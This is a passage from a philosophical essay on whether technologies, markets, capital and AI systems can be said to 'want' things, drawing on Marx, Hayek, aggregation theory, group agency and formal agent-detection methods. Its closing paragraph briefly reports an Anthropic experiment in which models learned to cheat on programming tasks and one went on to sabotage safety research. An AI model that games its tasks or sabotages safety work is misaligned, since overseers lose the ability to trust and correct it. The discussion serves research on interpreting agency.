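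Hornborg also needs an argument against Dennett. If only sentient things can be agents, as Hornborg holds, a chess computer has no more agency than a doorstop, even though we predict its moves by attributing wants to it. The disagreement doesn't affect mugs, looms and speed bumps, which fail Dennett's test too, because attributing wants to them doesn't help us predict what they do.

### Value as an "automatic subject"

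In his account of fetishism, Karl Marx warns against treating commodities as if they had lives of their own, but three chapters later he seems to treat capital that way. In *The General Formula for Capital*, he compares two kinds of exchange. In the first, a peasant sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. Marx writes this as C–M–C (commodity, money, commodity), and it ends when the peasant has his clothes. In the second, a merchant buys 2,000 lb of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. This is M–C–M′, where M′ is the original money plus an increase. It has no natural end, because the £110 can start another round just as the £100 did.

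In this second circuit, value grows as it passes from money to goods and back. In the 1887 English translation, value thereby "assumes an automatically active character". In the later Penguin translation, which is closer to the German, it becomes an "automatic subject". Marx adds that value brings forth living offspring, or at least lays golden eggs.

The golden eggs suggest that Marx was being ironic. *Notes on CAPITAL*, a commentary on the chapter, warns that value "cannot puff itself up like Mr Toad" and that, in Marx's own theory, workers add the extra value. Marx says at the end of the chapter that he has described capital as it appears within the sphere of circulation. On this reading, the automatic subject is another case of fetishism, in which money seems to grow by itself because we see only the buying and selling.

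The historian Moishe Postone took the phrase much more literally. In *After Marxism*, a review of Postone's main book, Martin Jay quotes him describing capital as a "self-grounding, self-moving Subject" that people would have to abolish to overcome their alienation. Jackson notes that Werner Bonefeld thought Postone's theory of capital as a subject was too affirmative, and that other critics complained it left too little room for workers to change anything.

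Marx's description of the capitalist offers a position between the two readings. He writes that the expansion of value becomes the capitalist's "subjective aim", and that the capitalist is capital "personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". The aim belongs to the merchant, and the circuit explains why he has it. The growth is automatic only if somebody keeps reinvesting. A merchant who makes 10 per cent on each round and reinvests everything turns £100 into £259 in ten rounds. If he spends his £10 profit each time, he still has £100.

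Competition gives merchants a reason to reinvest even if they aren't greedy, since a rival with more capital may be able to undersell them. Pfeifer concludes that the capitalist's desire is a product of the social relations of exchange, not of free individual choice. Even if that is true, the relations themselves need not desire anything. An army's system of ranks makes officers want promotion, for example, but we wouldn't say that the system itself wants anything.

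The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai offered a different reason for attending to things in *The Social Life of Things* (1986). He accepted that people give things their meanings, but he thought researchers could learn those meanings by following things from hand to hand, an approach he called a kind of methodological fetishism. Suppose a gold ring goes from a jeweller to a bride, and twenty years later to a pawnbroker. It is a commodity in the shop, stops being one at the wedding, and becomes one again when the family runs short of money. By following the ring, we learn about marriage, debt and what people refuse to sell, which we might have missed by interviewing the jeweller. Appadurai's method requires the ring to have a history but doesn't require it to want anything, so it conflicts with Hornborg's view only if a researcher starts to treat the ring's route as something the ring planned.

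### Whether a market has ends of its own

Friedrich Hayek, an economist who admired markets, argued that a market has no single set of ends. This counts against the idea that the market as a whole has wants even if individual goods do not. A household or a firm can rank its aims and divide its resources among them. The people in a market pursue many separate aims that nobody has ranked against one another, so Hayek thought it misleading to call a whole market an "economy" in this sense.

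Hayek's 1945 example of tin shows why a market can look purposeful. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and people all over the world use less of it, most of them without knowing about the mine. An outside observer might say that the market wanted to save tin. Hayek's explanation is that each user wanted to save money and needed to know only the price.

An observer could reply that Hayek has explained how the market works inside, but that it may still behave as if it were one agent. Economists examine this precisely by asking whether the total of what everyone buys could be the choice of one consistent shopper.

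Two hypothetical buyers each have 8 to spend on two goods, X and Y. One wants four units of Y before any X, and the other wants four units of X before any Y. Each spends whatever is left on the other good. The table shows their purchases at two sets of prices.

| | X costs 1, Y costs 2 | X costs 2, Y costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who wants Y first | 0 X and 4 Y | 2 X and 4 Y |
| Buyer who wants X first | 4 X and 2 Y | 4 X and 0 Y |
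| Both together | 4 X and 6 Y | 6 X and 4 Y |

At the first prices, the two together spend all 16 on 4 X and 6 Y, though they could have bought 6 X and 4 Y for 14. A single shopper who made that choice, and who always prefers more to less, must prefer 4 X and 6 Y to 6 X and 4 Y. At the second prices, the two spend 16 on 6 X and 4 Y, though 4 X and 6 Y would have cost only 14. The same reasoning now implies the opposite preference, so no single shopper with consistent preferences could have made both choices.

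Both buyers have chosen consistently. The one who wants Y first clearly prefers the 2 X and 4 Y she bought at the second prices to 4 Y alone, but she couldn't have afforded them at the first prices, when they would have cost her 10. Together, though, the two buy more of whichever good is more expensive. When Y becomes cheap, the buyer who puts Y first has money left over and spends it on X.

Real people are inconsistent too, and we still say that they want things, but we can usually explain a person's odd choice as a mistake or a change of mind. In this example nobody made a mistake or changed their mind. An imaginary shopper whose tastes changed whenever prices did would fit the totals, but to know what she wanted we would first have to work out the two buyers' purchases.

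The example is not a freak. Between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu examined what total demand can look like when every individual is consistent. They worked with excess demand, which is the amount of a good that people want to have at given prices minus the amount they already own. If p stands for the price of each good and z for the total excess demand for it, then:

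p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + pₙzₙ = 0

This holds because people in their model pay for what they buy by selling something else. Total excess demand also changes without jumps as prices change, and stays the same if every price doubles. Debreu proved that these three conditions are almost the only restrictions on total excess demand. As long as no price is close to zero, any pattern that meets them could come from some group of consistent people, and the group needs no more members than there are goods.

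An example Herbert Scarf published in 1960 is a problem for even the modest idea that a market "wants" to balance supply and demand. It describes an economy with three goods and three types of consumer, in which the price of each good rises when people want more of it than there is and falls when they want less. Unless prices start at the point where supply and demand balance for every good, they circle forever without reaching it.

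These results concern what is possible if people can have any tastes and possessions. They show that we can't infer that a market behaves like one agent from the fact that each person in it does. They don't imply that demand in real markets is chaotic, and most goods do sell less when their prices rise. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin also showed in 1996 that someone who knows each person's income, and not just the totals, can identify patterns that no group of consistent people would produce.

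A group of buyers sometimes does behave like a single shopper. William Gorman found in 1953 that this happens if, at any given prices, everybody would spend an extra pound in the same way, because then it doesn't matter who has the money. In the example it matters a good deal. If we take 2 from the buyer who wants X first and give it to the other while X costs 1 and Y costs 2, the pair buys 6 X and 5 Y instead of 4 X and 6 Y. Buyers with different tastes can also behave like one shopper if their shares of total income stay fixed. Suppose one buyer always spends three quarters of her money on X and the other always spends a quarter. With 8 each, they buy exactly as much of each good as one shopper who has 16 and spends half of it on each.

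But total purchases can look consistent without reflecting anyone's wants. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that shoppers who chose at random among the things they could afford would still, on average, buy less of a good when its price rose. If a thousand shoppers each divided their money between X and Y at random, together they would spend about half of it on each, much like a single shopper who carefully split her budget in two.

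### Why a corporation is different

The two buyers could become one consistent chooser by agreeing on a rule, such as pooling their 16 and always buying equal amounts of each good. They would then get five and a third of each at either set of prices. Corporations have rules of this kind, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that such rules can make them agents.

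Taking votes is not enough. Suppose three directors agree that their company should build a factory only if demand will last and the company can borrow cheaply.

| | Will demand last? | Can we borrow cheaply? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee consistent answers if it accepts every combination of consistent opinions, treats the members equally, and settles each question in the same way, based only on their opinions on that question.

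A board can avoid the problem by giving up one of these requirements. For example, it can vote on the two conditions and let the decision follow from those votes. It then builds the factory even though two of the three directors are against it. List and Pettit take such cases as a reason to attribute judgements and aims to the group itself, since we can't infer them from what most members think. This also partly answers the suggestion that "Acme wants" is just shorthand for what Acme's staff want, though people still have to carry out the decision.

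A corporation can notice an inconsistency because somebody has the job of comparing its minutes and accounts, but nobody has that job in an ordinary market. The two buyers may never meet, and neither has any reason to mind that their combined purchases would make no sense as one person's choice. The market therefore lacks Okasha's unity of purpose and has no procedure for creating it.

### Whether capital needs a consistent shopper

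Land attributes a purpose to capital as a whole. If we had to infer that purpose from what everybody buys, the results about aggregation would be a serious obstacle, because the purchases may not fit any single purpose.

Land's best reply is to distinguish consumption from the accumulation of capital. In Marx's terms, the two buyers are engaged in C–M–C, selling commodities for money to buy other commodities. They want different things, and their wants can be satisfied. In M–C–M′, where money buys commodities to be sold for more money, everyone wants the same thing and prefers £110 to £100. A market could therefore show a steady drive to accumulate even if consumers as a group were completely inconsistent. Fashions might go round in circles, for example, while the firms that followed them kept growing.

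Economic theory gives this reply some support. Firms that take prices as given and try to maximize profit together behave like a single profit-maximizing firm. Suppose X sells for 1 and Y for 2. One firm can make 5 X or 3 Y, and chooses 3 Y, worth 6. Another can make 8 X or 3 Y, and chooses 8 X, worth 8. A single owner of both firms would make the same choices, because the highest possible total, 14, is the sum of each firm's highest value. The difficulty with the two buyers came from their separate budgets, but firms in this theory have no fixed budget.

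The firms together behave like a single capital only while none of them can affect prices or one another's profits. Suppose two airlines earn 10 million each when both keep fares high. If one cuts its fares, it earns 12 million and the other earns 3 million. If both cut, they earn 6 million each. Each airline earns more by cutting its fares, whatever the other does, so both cut and their total falls from 20 million to 12 million. A single owner of both airlines who wanted to accumulate capital would keep both fares high. Competition, which is supposed to force capital to grow, therefore also stops the separate firms from behaving like a single capital.

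It can also be unclear what counts as more capital. Suppose X and Y are now two kinds of machine, and one stock has 4 X and 6 Y while another has 6 X and 4 Y. If X costs 1 and Y costs 2, the first stock is worth 16 and the second 14. If the prices are swapped, the second is worth more. A firm can use the prices it faces, but prices for the economy as a whole depend partly on what consumers want and which of them have money, so the problem of the inconsistent consumer arises here too. The choice of prices matters less over a century in which the stock of nearly every kind of machine has grown.

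Land can therefore defend the claim that a great many firms persistently pursue growth, and that others usually replace those that stop. He needs a further argument to show that capital itself has a purpose. Every runner in a race may want to win, and another may replace anyone who drops out, without the field as a whole trying to win.

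## How to test whether talk of wants improves prediction

Anyone who says that a technology wants something can usually cite past events that fit, but these events are weak evidence. People readily see motives in things that have none, and any behaviour can look rational if we assume the right goal. A good test has to allow for both problems.

### Motives in moving triangles

Veit used a film of two triangles and a circle to illustrate how easily people see intentions. Heider and Simmel made the film by moving cardboard shapes a little at a time and photographing them after each move (*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, 1944). It lasts about two and a half minutes and also shows a rectangle with a section that opens like a door.

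Heider and Simmel asked a first group of 34 students to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living things, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 of them told a connected story. In one story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, but she arrives with another man and the two men fight.

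The psychologists told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people and asked what each shape was like. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar. They then ran the film backwards for a third group of 44 students. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One saw a prisoner escaping from his executioner, and another saw parents arguing over a child. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of later research, reports that films of 13 to 23 seconds, with other shapes, can also suggest rich stories.

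Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that the triangles "fight" and that one "chases" the other, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. Dennett could point to this as a real simplification, but the students were describing a film they had already seen, and nobody asked them to predict anything. A better test would stop the film halfway and check whether viewers with a story in mind could predict where the triangles would go next more accurately than someone who simply extended the triangles' paths.

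### A goal for every behaviour

Robin Hanson had worried that we could find a set of preferences to explain any behaviour, even a random string of coin tosses. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this worry more precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). To work out what someone wants from what she does, we have to assume something about how she turns her wants into actions, because different combinations of wants and ways of acting on them can produce the same behaviour.

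Suppose a chess player leaves her queen undefended and loses the game. She may have wanted to win and overlooked a threat. But her moves also fit a player who never makes mistakes and wanted to lose in exactly this way, or one who wanted any game but this one and always acts against her aims.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. Once we have a full description of what the player does, adding "she wants to do exactly that" makes it hardly any more complicated. The plausible explanation may well be more complicated, because it has to include both what she wants and what kinds of mistake she makes. Watching more games wouldn't help us choose either, since we can adjust all three explanations to fit whatever she does. We prefer the first because we already know something about people, for instance that chess players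 generally want to win.

This is a serious problem for someone who wants to help the player get what she really wants. It matters less to Dennett, who is interested in prediction. "She wants to do whatever she does" predicts nothing unless we already know from another source what she does. We can keep such explanations out of a test by having people name the possible goals before they see the record.

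### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's comparison into a calculation. It leaves out the design stance and compares describing a system as a device with describing it as an agent. A device responds to its inputs by a rule, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent has a goal and usually, but not always, takes the action that best serves it.

Each description gives a probability to every step the system might take. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps it did take gives the probability of the whole record. Orseau and colleagues average this over all the devices they are considering, and separately over all the goals, giving more weight to those that were more plausible beforehand. They then apply Bayes' rule:

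P(agent | record) = P(agent) × P(record | agent) ÷ [P(agent) × P(record | agent) + P(device) × P(record | device)]

Orseau and colleagues set the prior probabilities, P(agent) and P(device), at one half each, but other people may choose different priors. Suppose the record is 40 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. With equal priors, the probability that the system is an agent is 40/41, or nearly 98 per cent. Someone who thought beforehand that only one such system in 1,000 was an agent should put the probability at about 4 per cent.

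Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle in a simulated maze that contained a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. They allowed agents four possible goals, one for each balloon. Their devices could respond only to what was directly in front of the triangle and to the direction of its last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion rules that assign one fixed move to each situation.

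| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Went round in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

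These odds come from the logarithms in the paper. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the wall-following run, so the table uses the ones less favourable to the device.

The result for random movement is less informative than it looks, because the method compares only the descriptions it is given, and one can win because the alternative was poor. A third description, under which the triangle picks each of the four moves with equal probability, would have beaten the device description by about 20 to 1.

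In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. An agent with a fixed goal did worse than the devices, by about a trillion to 1. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal, it did better than the devices, by about 700 trillion to 1. This allowance seems fair, because people do change their minds. The method also treats a change of goal as improbable, with a chance of only about 1 in 21 after 20 steps. Without such a penalty, we could explain any random walk by giving the triangle a new goal at every step.

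An experimenter can choose the triangle's moves in this simulation. When she steers it to the magenta balloon, the method correctly detects a goal, but the goal is hers. Heider and Simmel also moved their triangles by hand. The triangle's path can be good evidence that something is steering it towards a balloon without showing whether that thing is inside the triangle.

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because a rule for its switch describes it about as simply as a goal does. They contrast it with a part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead. Describing that part as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

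But the short description leaves a lot of calculation to whoever uses it. A device can also contain a program that calculates the best way to reach a goal. If we ignore computing time, describing an agent as a device therefore lengthens the description by at most the fixed length of such a program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to run. Their method doesn't penalise agents for planning time, however, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They propose to compensate by treating goals as less probable, but how much less is a matter of choice. They accept that the result depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power, as it did for Dennett's Martians.

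### Moving the goal

Suppose a system can step left or right along a line, with a goal some distance to its right, and it moves right in nine of ten steps. Under an agent model that gives each step towards the goal a probability of 0.9, the probability of this exact sequence is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. If each step were a fair coin toss, the probability would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The sequence is therefore about 40 times as probable under the agent model.

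But perhaps the system drifts to the right with a probability of 0.9 at each step, wherever the goal is. This drift model also gives the record a probability of 0.039. A longer record of the same kind would not distinguish the two models, because they make the same prediction at every step.

We can separate the models by moving the goal to the left. If the system now moves left in nine of the next ten steps, the probability of this second record is again 0.039 under the agent model. Under the drift model, each step still has a 0.9 probability of going right, so the probability of the record is only 0.1⁹ × 0.9, or 0.0000000009. The ratio is 9⁸, or about 43 million, to 1 in favor of the agent model.

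| Model | Goal on the right, 9 of 10 steps right | Goal on the left, 9 of 10 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the goal, 90% of the time | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Drifts right, 90% of the time | 0.039 | 0.0000000009 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |

The figure of 43 million exaggerates the evidence against drift in general, because this drift model keeps predicting steps to the right however often that prediction fails. Orseau and colleagues use a method that estimates each model's error rate from the record. Under their formulas, the probability of all 20 steps together is 1 in 3,990 for an agent of unknown accuracy and about 1 in 3.9 million for a drift of unknown strength and direction. The evidence still supports the agent model, but by about 970 to 1.

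A simple rule can also be enough to follow a goal. If the goal is a lamp, the rule "step towards the light" predicts the system's movements exactly as well as an agent model does. To separate the two, we could bend the line into a ring and fence off the short way to the lamp, so that the system can reach it only by first moving away from it. If the system takes four steps the long way round, an agent model that allows for the fence beats the rule by 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1. We could write a new rule for fences and another for the next obstacle, but Bennett's unity condition would then favour the goal, because one goal covers all the cases.

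### A trend in technology

Much of Kelly's evidence consists of curves, such as the fifty-year fall in the cost of computer chips. "Technology wants chips to be cheap" and "the cost falls by so much a year" both fit this curve and lead us to expect the same cost next year. A longer curve doesn't help us choose between them, so we need a case in which something blocked the usual way of cutting costs.

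Governments provided a test in 1987, when they agreed to cut production of CFCs, the gases then used in most household refrigerators. Manufacturers switched to other gases, and refrigerators kept spreading. A forecast that only extended the curve for CFC sales would have been badly wrong. Someone who said that refrigeration wanted to spread would have been right, but so would someone who said that people wanted cold food and manufacturers wanted to sell them refrigerators.

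To separate these two explanations, we need cases in which people no longer want the technology. Suppose ten countries restrict a technology for a while. In five, people still want it afterwards, and in the other five they have lost interest. One forecaster believes the technology itself wants to spread, so she gives every country an 80 per cent chance of returning to the old level of use within five years. Another looks only at what people want, so he gives the first five countries an 80 per cent chance and the rest 20 per cent.

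If the technology recovers in the first five countries and not in the others, the second forecaster's probability for that result is 4⁵, or 1,024, times as high as the first forecaster's. If it recovers in all ten, the first forecaster's probability is higher by the same factor. Both have to say beforehand which technology they mean and what will count as recovery. Otherwise they could switch to another measure when the first stops rising, as Kelly allowed himself to do with Moore's Law.

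Some technologies might spread even where nobody wants them. A computer worm can keep copying itself between machines whose owners all want it gone, long after its author has lost interest. Even then, attributing a want to the worm helps only if it predicts the spread better than a rule such as "it copies itself to any machine that has this flaw".

The test would be harder to run on Land's claim about capital. Nearly all investors prefer more money to less, so we would make the same predictions in almost every case whether we attributed wants to capital or only to investors.

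### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) if its actions had different effects. From this definition they derive an algorithm for finding agents from data. They were concerned that people who use causal models to study AI safety often assume which parts are agents, and that a wrong assumption can lead to mistakes about safety.

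If a plumber swaps the hot and cold taps in a shower, the person using it soon learns to turn the other tap. We can make a similar swap with a thermostat by connecting its switch to an air conditioner instead of a heater. On a cold day the thermostat turns the air conditioner on, the room gets colder, and the air conditioner stays on. The thermostat has not adapted, so it fails the test.

However, Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, point out that the definition takes into account how a system came to exist. An engineer who knew that the switch would control an air conditioner would have wired the thermostat the other way round, so the engineer and the thermostat together do adapt. Similarly, a male widowbird would not shorten his tail if long tails began to put females off, but selection would probably produce shorter tails over many generations.

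The test therefore helps locate a want. The wide-handled mugs and the red dot on the news app fail it, while the potters and the program that keeps testing new symbols pass.

The test is much harder to apply to technology as a whole. An experimenter can easily rewire a thermostat, but nobody can change what the spread of technology leads to and rerun the last century. The experimenter also has to give the system a chance to detect the change. Someone who doesn't know the taps have been swapped will turn the wrong one at first, even if he wants hot water.

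### Several goals for one machine

Even if a system passes these tests, we may not know which goal and beliefs to attribute to it. To address this, Biehl and Virgo assume that we know how the machine works internally and ask whether we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs. Those beliefs must change according to Bayes' rule whenever the machine receives an input, and its actions must be the best ones given those beliefs and some goal.

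Suppose a machine watches someone draw balls from an urn, putting each one back, and has a counter that goes up by one for each red ball and down by one for each blue ball. We could say that the machine thinks the urn is either two-thirds red or two-thirds blue, and that it started out treating these as equally likely. Each red ball should then double the odds that the urn is mostly red, so a count of 3 stands for odds of 8 to 1. We could also say that the machine thinks the urn is either three-quarters red or three-quarters blue. Each red ball should then triple the odds, so a count of 3 stands for 27 to 1. The machine follows Bayes' rule at every step under both interpretations, and nothing about the counter favours either.

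The machine's goal is also open to interpretation. Suppose it prints "mostly red" when the count is above zero and "mostly blue" when it is below. We could say that it wants to give the right answer, or equally that it believes its sensor swaps the two colours and wants to give the wrong one. Examining the real sensor would not settle this, because Biehl and Virgo require the machine's beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true.

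In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only what a system does, not what is inside it. They define a goal as an event, and call a system's behaviour optimal if no other behaviour would make that event more likely to happen at least once. They prove that every system behaves optimally for some combination of goal and beliefs, though the combination may be trivial. For example, if a system believes that success is impossible, whatever it does is as good as anything else.

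McGregor and colleagues also prove that every deterministic system, meaning one that always does the same thing after the same history, can be assigned a goal and a set of beliefs that make its behaviour the only optimal one. For instance, ticking once a second is the only optimal behaviour for a clock if we assign it the belief that one missed tick would make success impossible for ever.

A goal usually can't explain why a system acts at random. If tossing a coin to choose between left and right is optimal, then always going left is just as good, so the goal gives no reason to toss the coin. There are exceptions when a system has limited abilities. For example, a driver who can't remember whether he has already passed a junction may do best by choosing at random whether to turn.

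McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), who give the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, therefore question whether we can even in principle distinguish agents from other systems in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose. Their result rules out a behavioural test that allows every conceivable goal and belief. But Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals, chosen in advance, and the theorem doesn't rule out a fair comparison between those goals and a set of rules. The clock's supposed belief also doesn't help us predict anything, since we have to know when the clock ticks before we can state the belief. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such explanations will rarely if ever be useful. They also acknowledge as a crucial gap that their framework provides no way to tell which attributions are better than others.

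McGregor and colleagues found another reason to be cautious about attributing beliefs. Suppose a robot has to ring a bell at least once but can't hear it. Its first attempt works nine times out of ten. If it worked, the robot is now in a room where the left lever would ring the bell again. If it failed, the robot is in an identical-looking room where only the right lever works. The robot should pull the right lever, because if it is in the first room, it has already succeeded. Someone watching may conclude that it thinks it is in the second room, although the first is nine times as likely. McGregor and colleagues show that if a system has no limits on its abilities, we can always consistently attribute to it beliefs that change as if every earlier attempt had failed.

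### Language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are a good test case because many people already attribute wants to them and experimenters can easily change their circumstances. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the most capable model available, argues that the intentional stance explains their behaviour best. Thinking about a chatbot's graphics cards or the layers of its network does little to help someone get a useful answer from it.

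A commenter on the essay doubted that talk of wants would improve prediction much. In his view, we take different intentional stances towards different things. We expect a person who wants a warm house to plan ahead, perhaps by ordering fuel in the autumn, but we don't expect a thermostat to do so. We would have to learn separately what "wants" implies for a language model, and until we do, the word adds little.

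In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025), who had argued with Pettit that groups can be agents, draws a stronger conclusion from successful explanation. Unlike Dennett, he treats such success only as evidence that a system has a real capacity for agency. He compares this success to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. He thinks we have good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, but doesn't claim to settle whether any current system has free will.

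Some critics call a language model a "stochastic parrot", because it produces words that statistically fit its input and may have no stable beliefs. List replies, drawing on Levinstein and Herrmann, that accurate beliefs about the world would help a system predict text, so training it to predict text might give it internal states that work like beliefs. List also cites research that found information about places and times inside language models. On this view, whether a particular model has beliefs is largely an empirical question.

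Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more sceptical. They regard the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like, and say claims about real intentionality need independent support. They see no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. Users attributed understanding even to ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot, so a model that performs better might only make the same mistake more tempting. They add that finding a piece of information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it.

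Freire and colleagues also describe an experiment by Li and colleagues that partly meets this last concern. Li's team trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation. This is fairly good evidence for something like a belief about the board, but not for a desire to win, since the training involved only legal moves and not good ones.

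List's argument depends on which alternatives the intentional explanation has outperformed. One of the most serious is the proposal by Shanahan and colleagues, cited by Freire and colleagues, that we understand a chatbot's conversation as role-play. If a user asks a model to play a salesman and then, in a new conversation, a customer, it will argue first for a high price and then for a low one. We can predict each conversation quite well from what the character wants. But if we attributed the salesman's want to the model itself, we would mispredict the second conversation. The intentional stance can therefore predict a conversation well even if the model has no lasting wants of its own.

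Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to relying on the intentional stance. He largely accepted it as an account of what people mean by an agent. But arguments that AI could be catastrophic concern what a system will do in circumstances nobody has yet observed. Even if attributing goals to a system has predicted its behaviour well, he argued, we need a further reason to expect those predictions to hold in new circumstances. That reason might come from how the system works inside or from what its training tends to produce.

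In the drift example, the agent and drift models fitted the first ten steps equally well and then made opposite predictions, so a good fit to past behaviour is not enough. The same can happen with a language model that books flights. Suppose it has picked the cheapest flight 100 times out of 100, but the cheapest flight was always at the top of the list. "It wants the cheapest flight" and "it picks the first flight" fit the record equally well. A developer can easily test which predicts better by shuffling the list. She can't so easily test what the model would do if it could change the prices, and she may not think to try.

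It is reasonable to call an intentional description good only if it also works in new conditions, but a developer can't use that standard to tell beforehand which description will meet it. In Anthropic's experiment with programming tasks, both versions of the model learned to cheat, so someone who had seen only the cheating could not have told which of them would go on to sabotage safety research.
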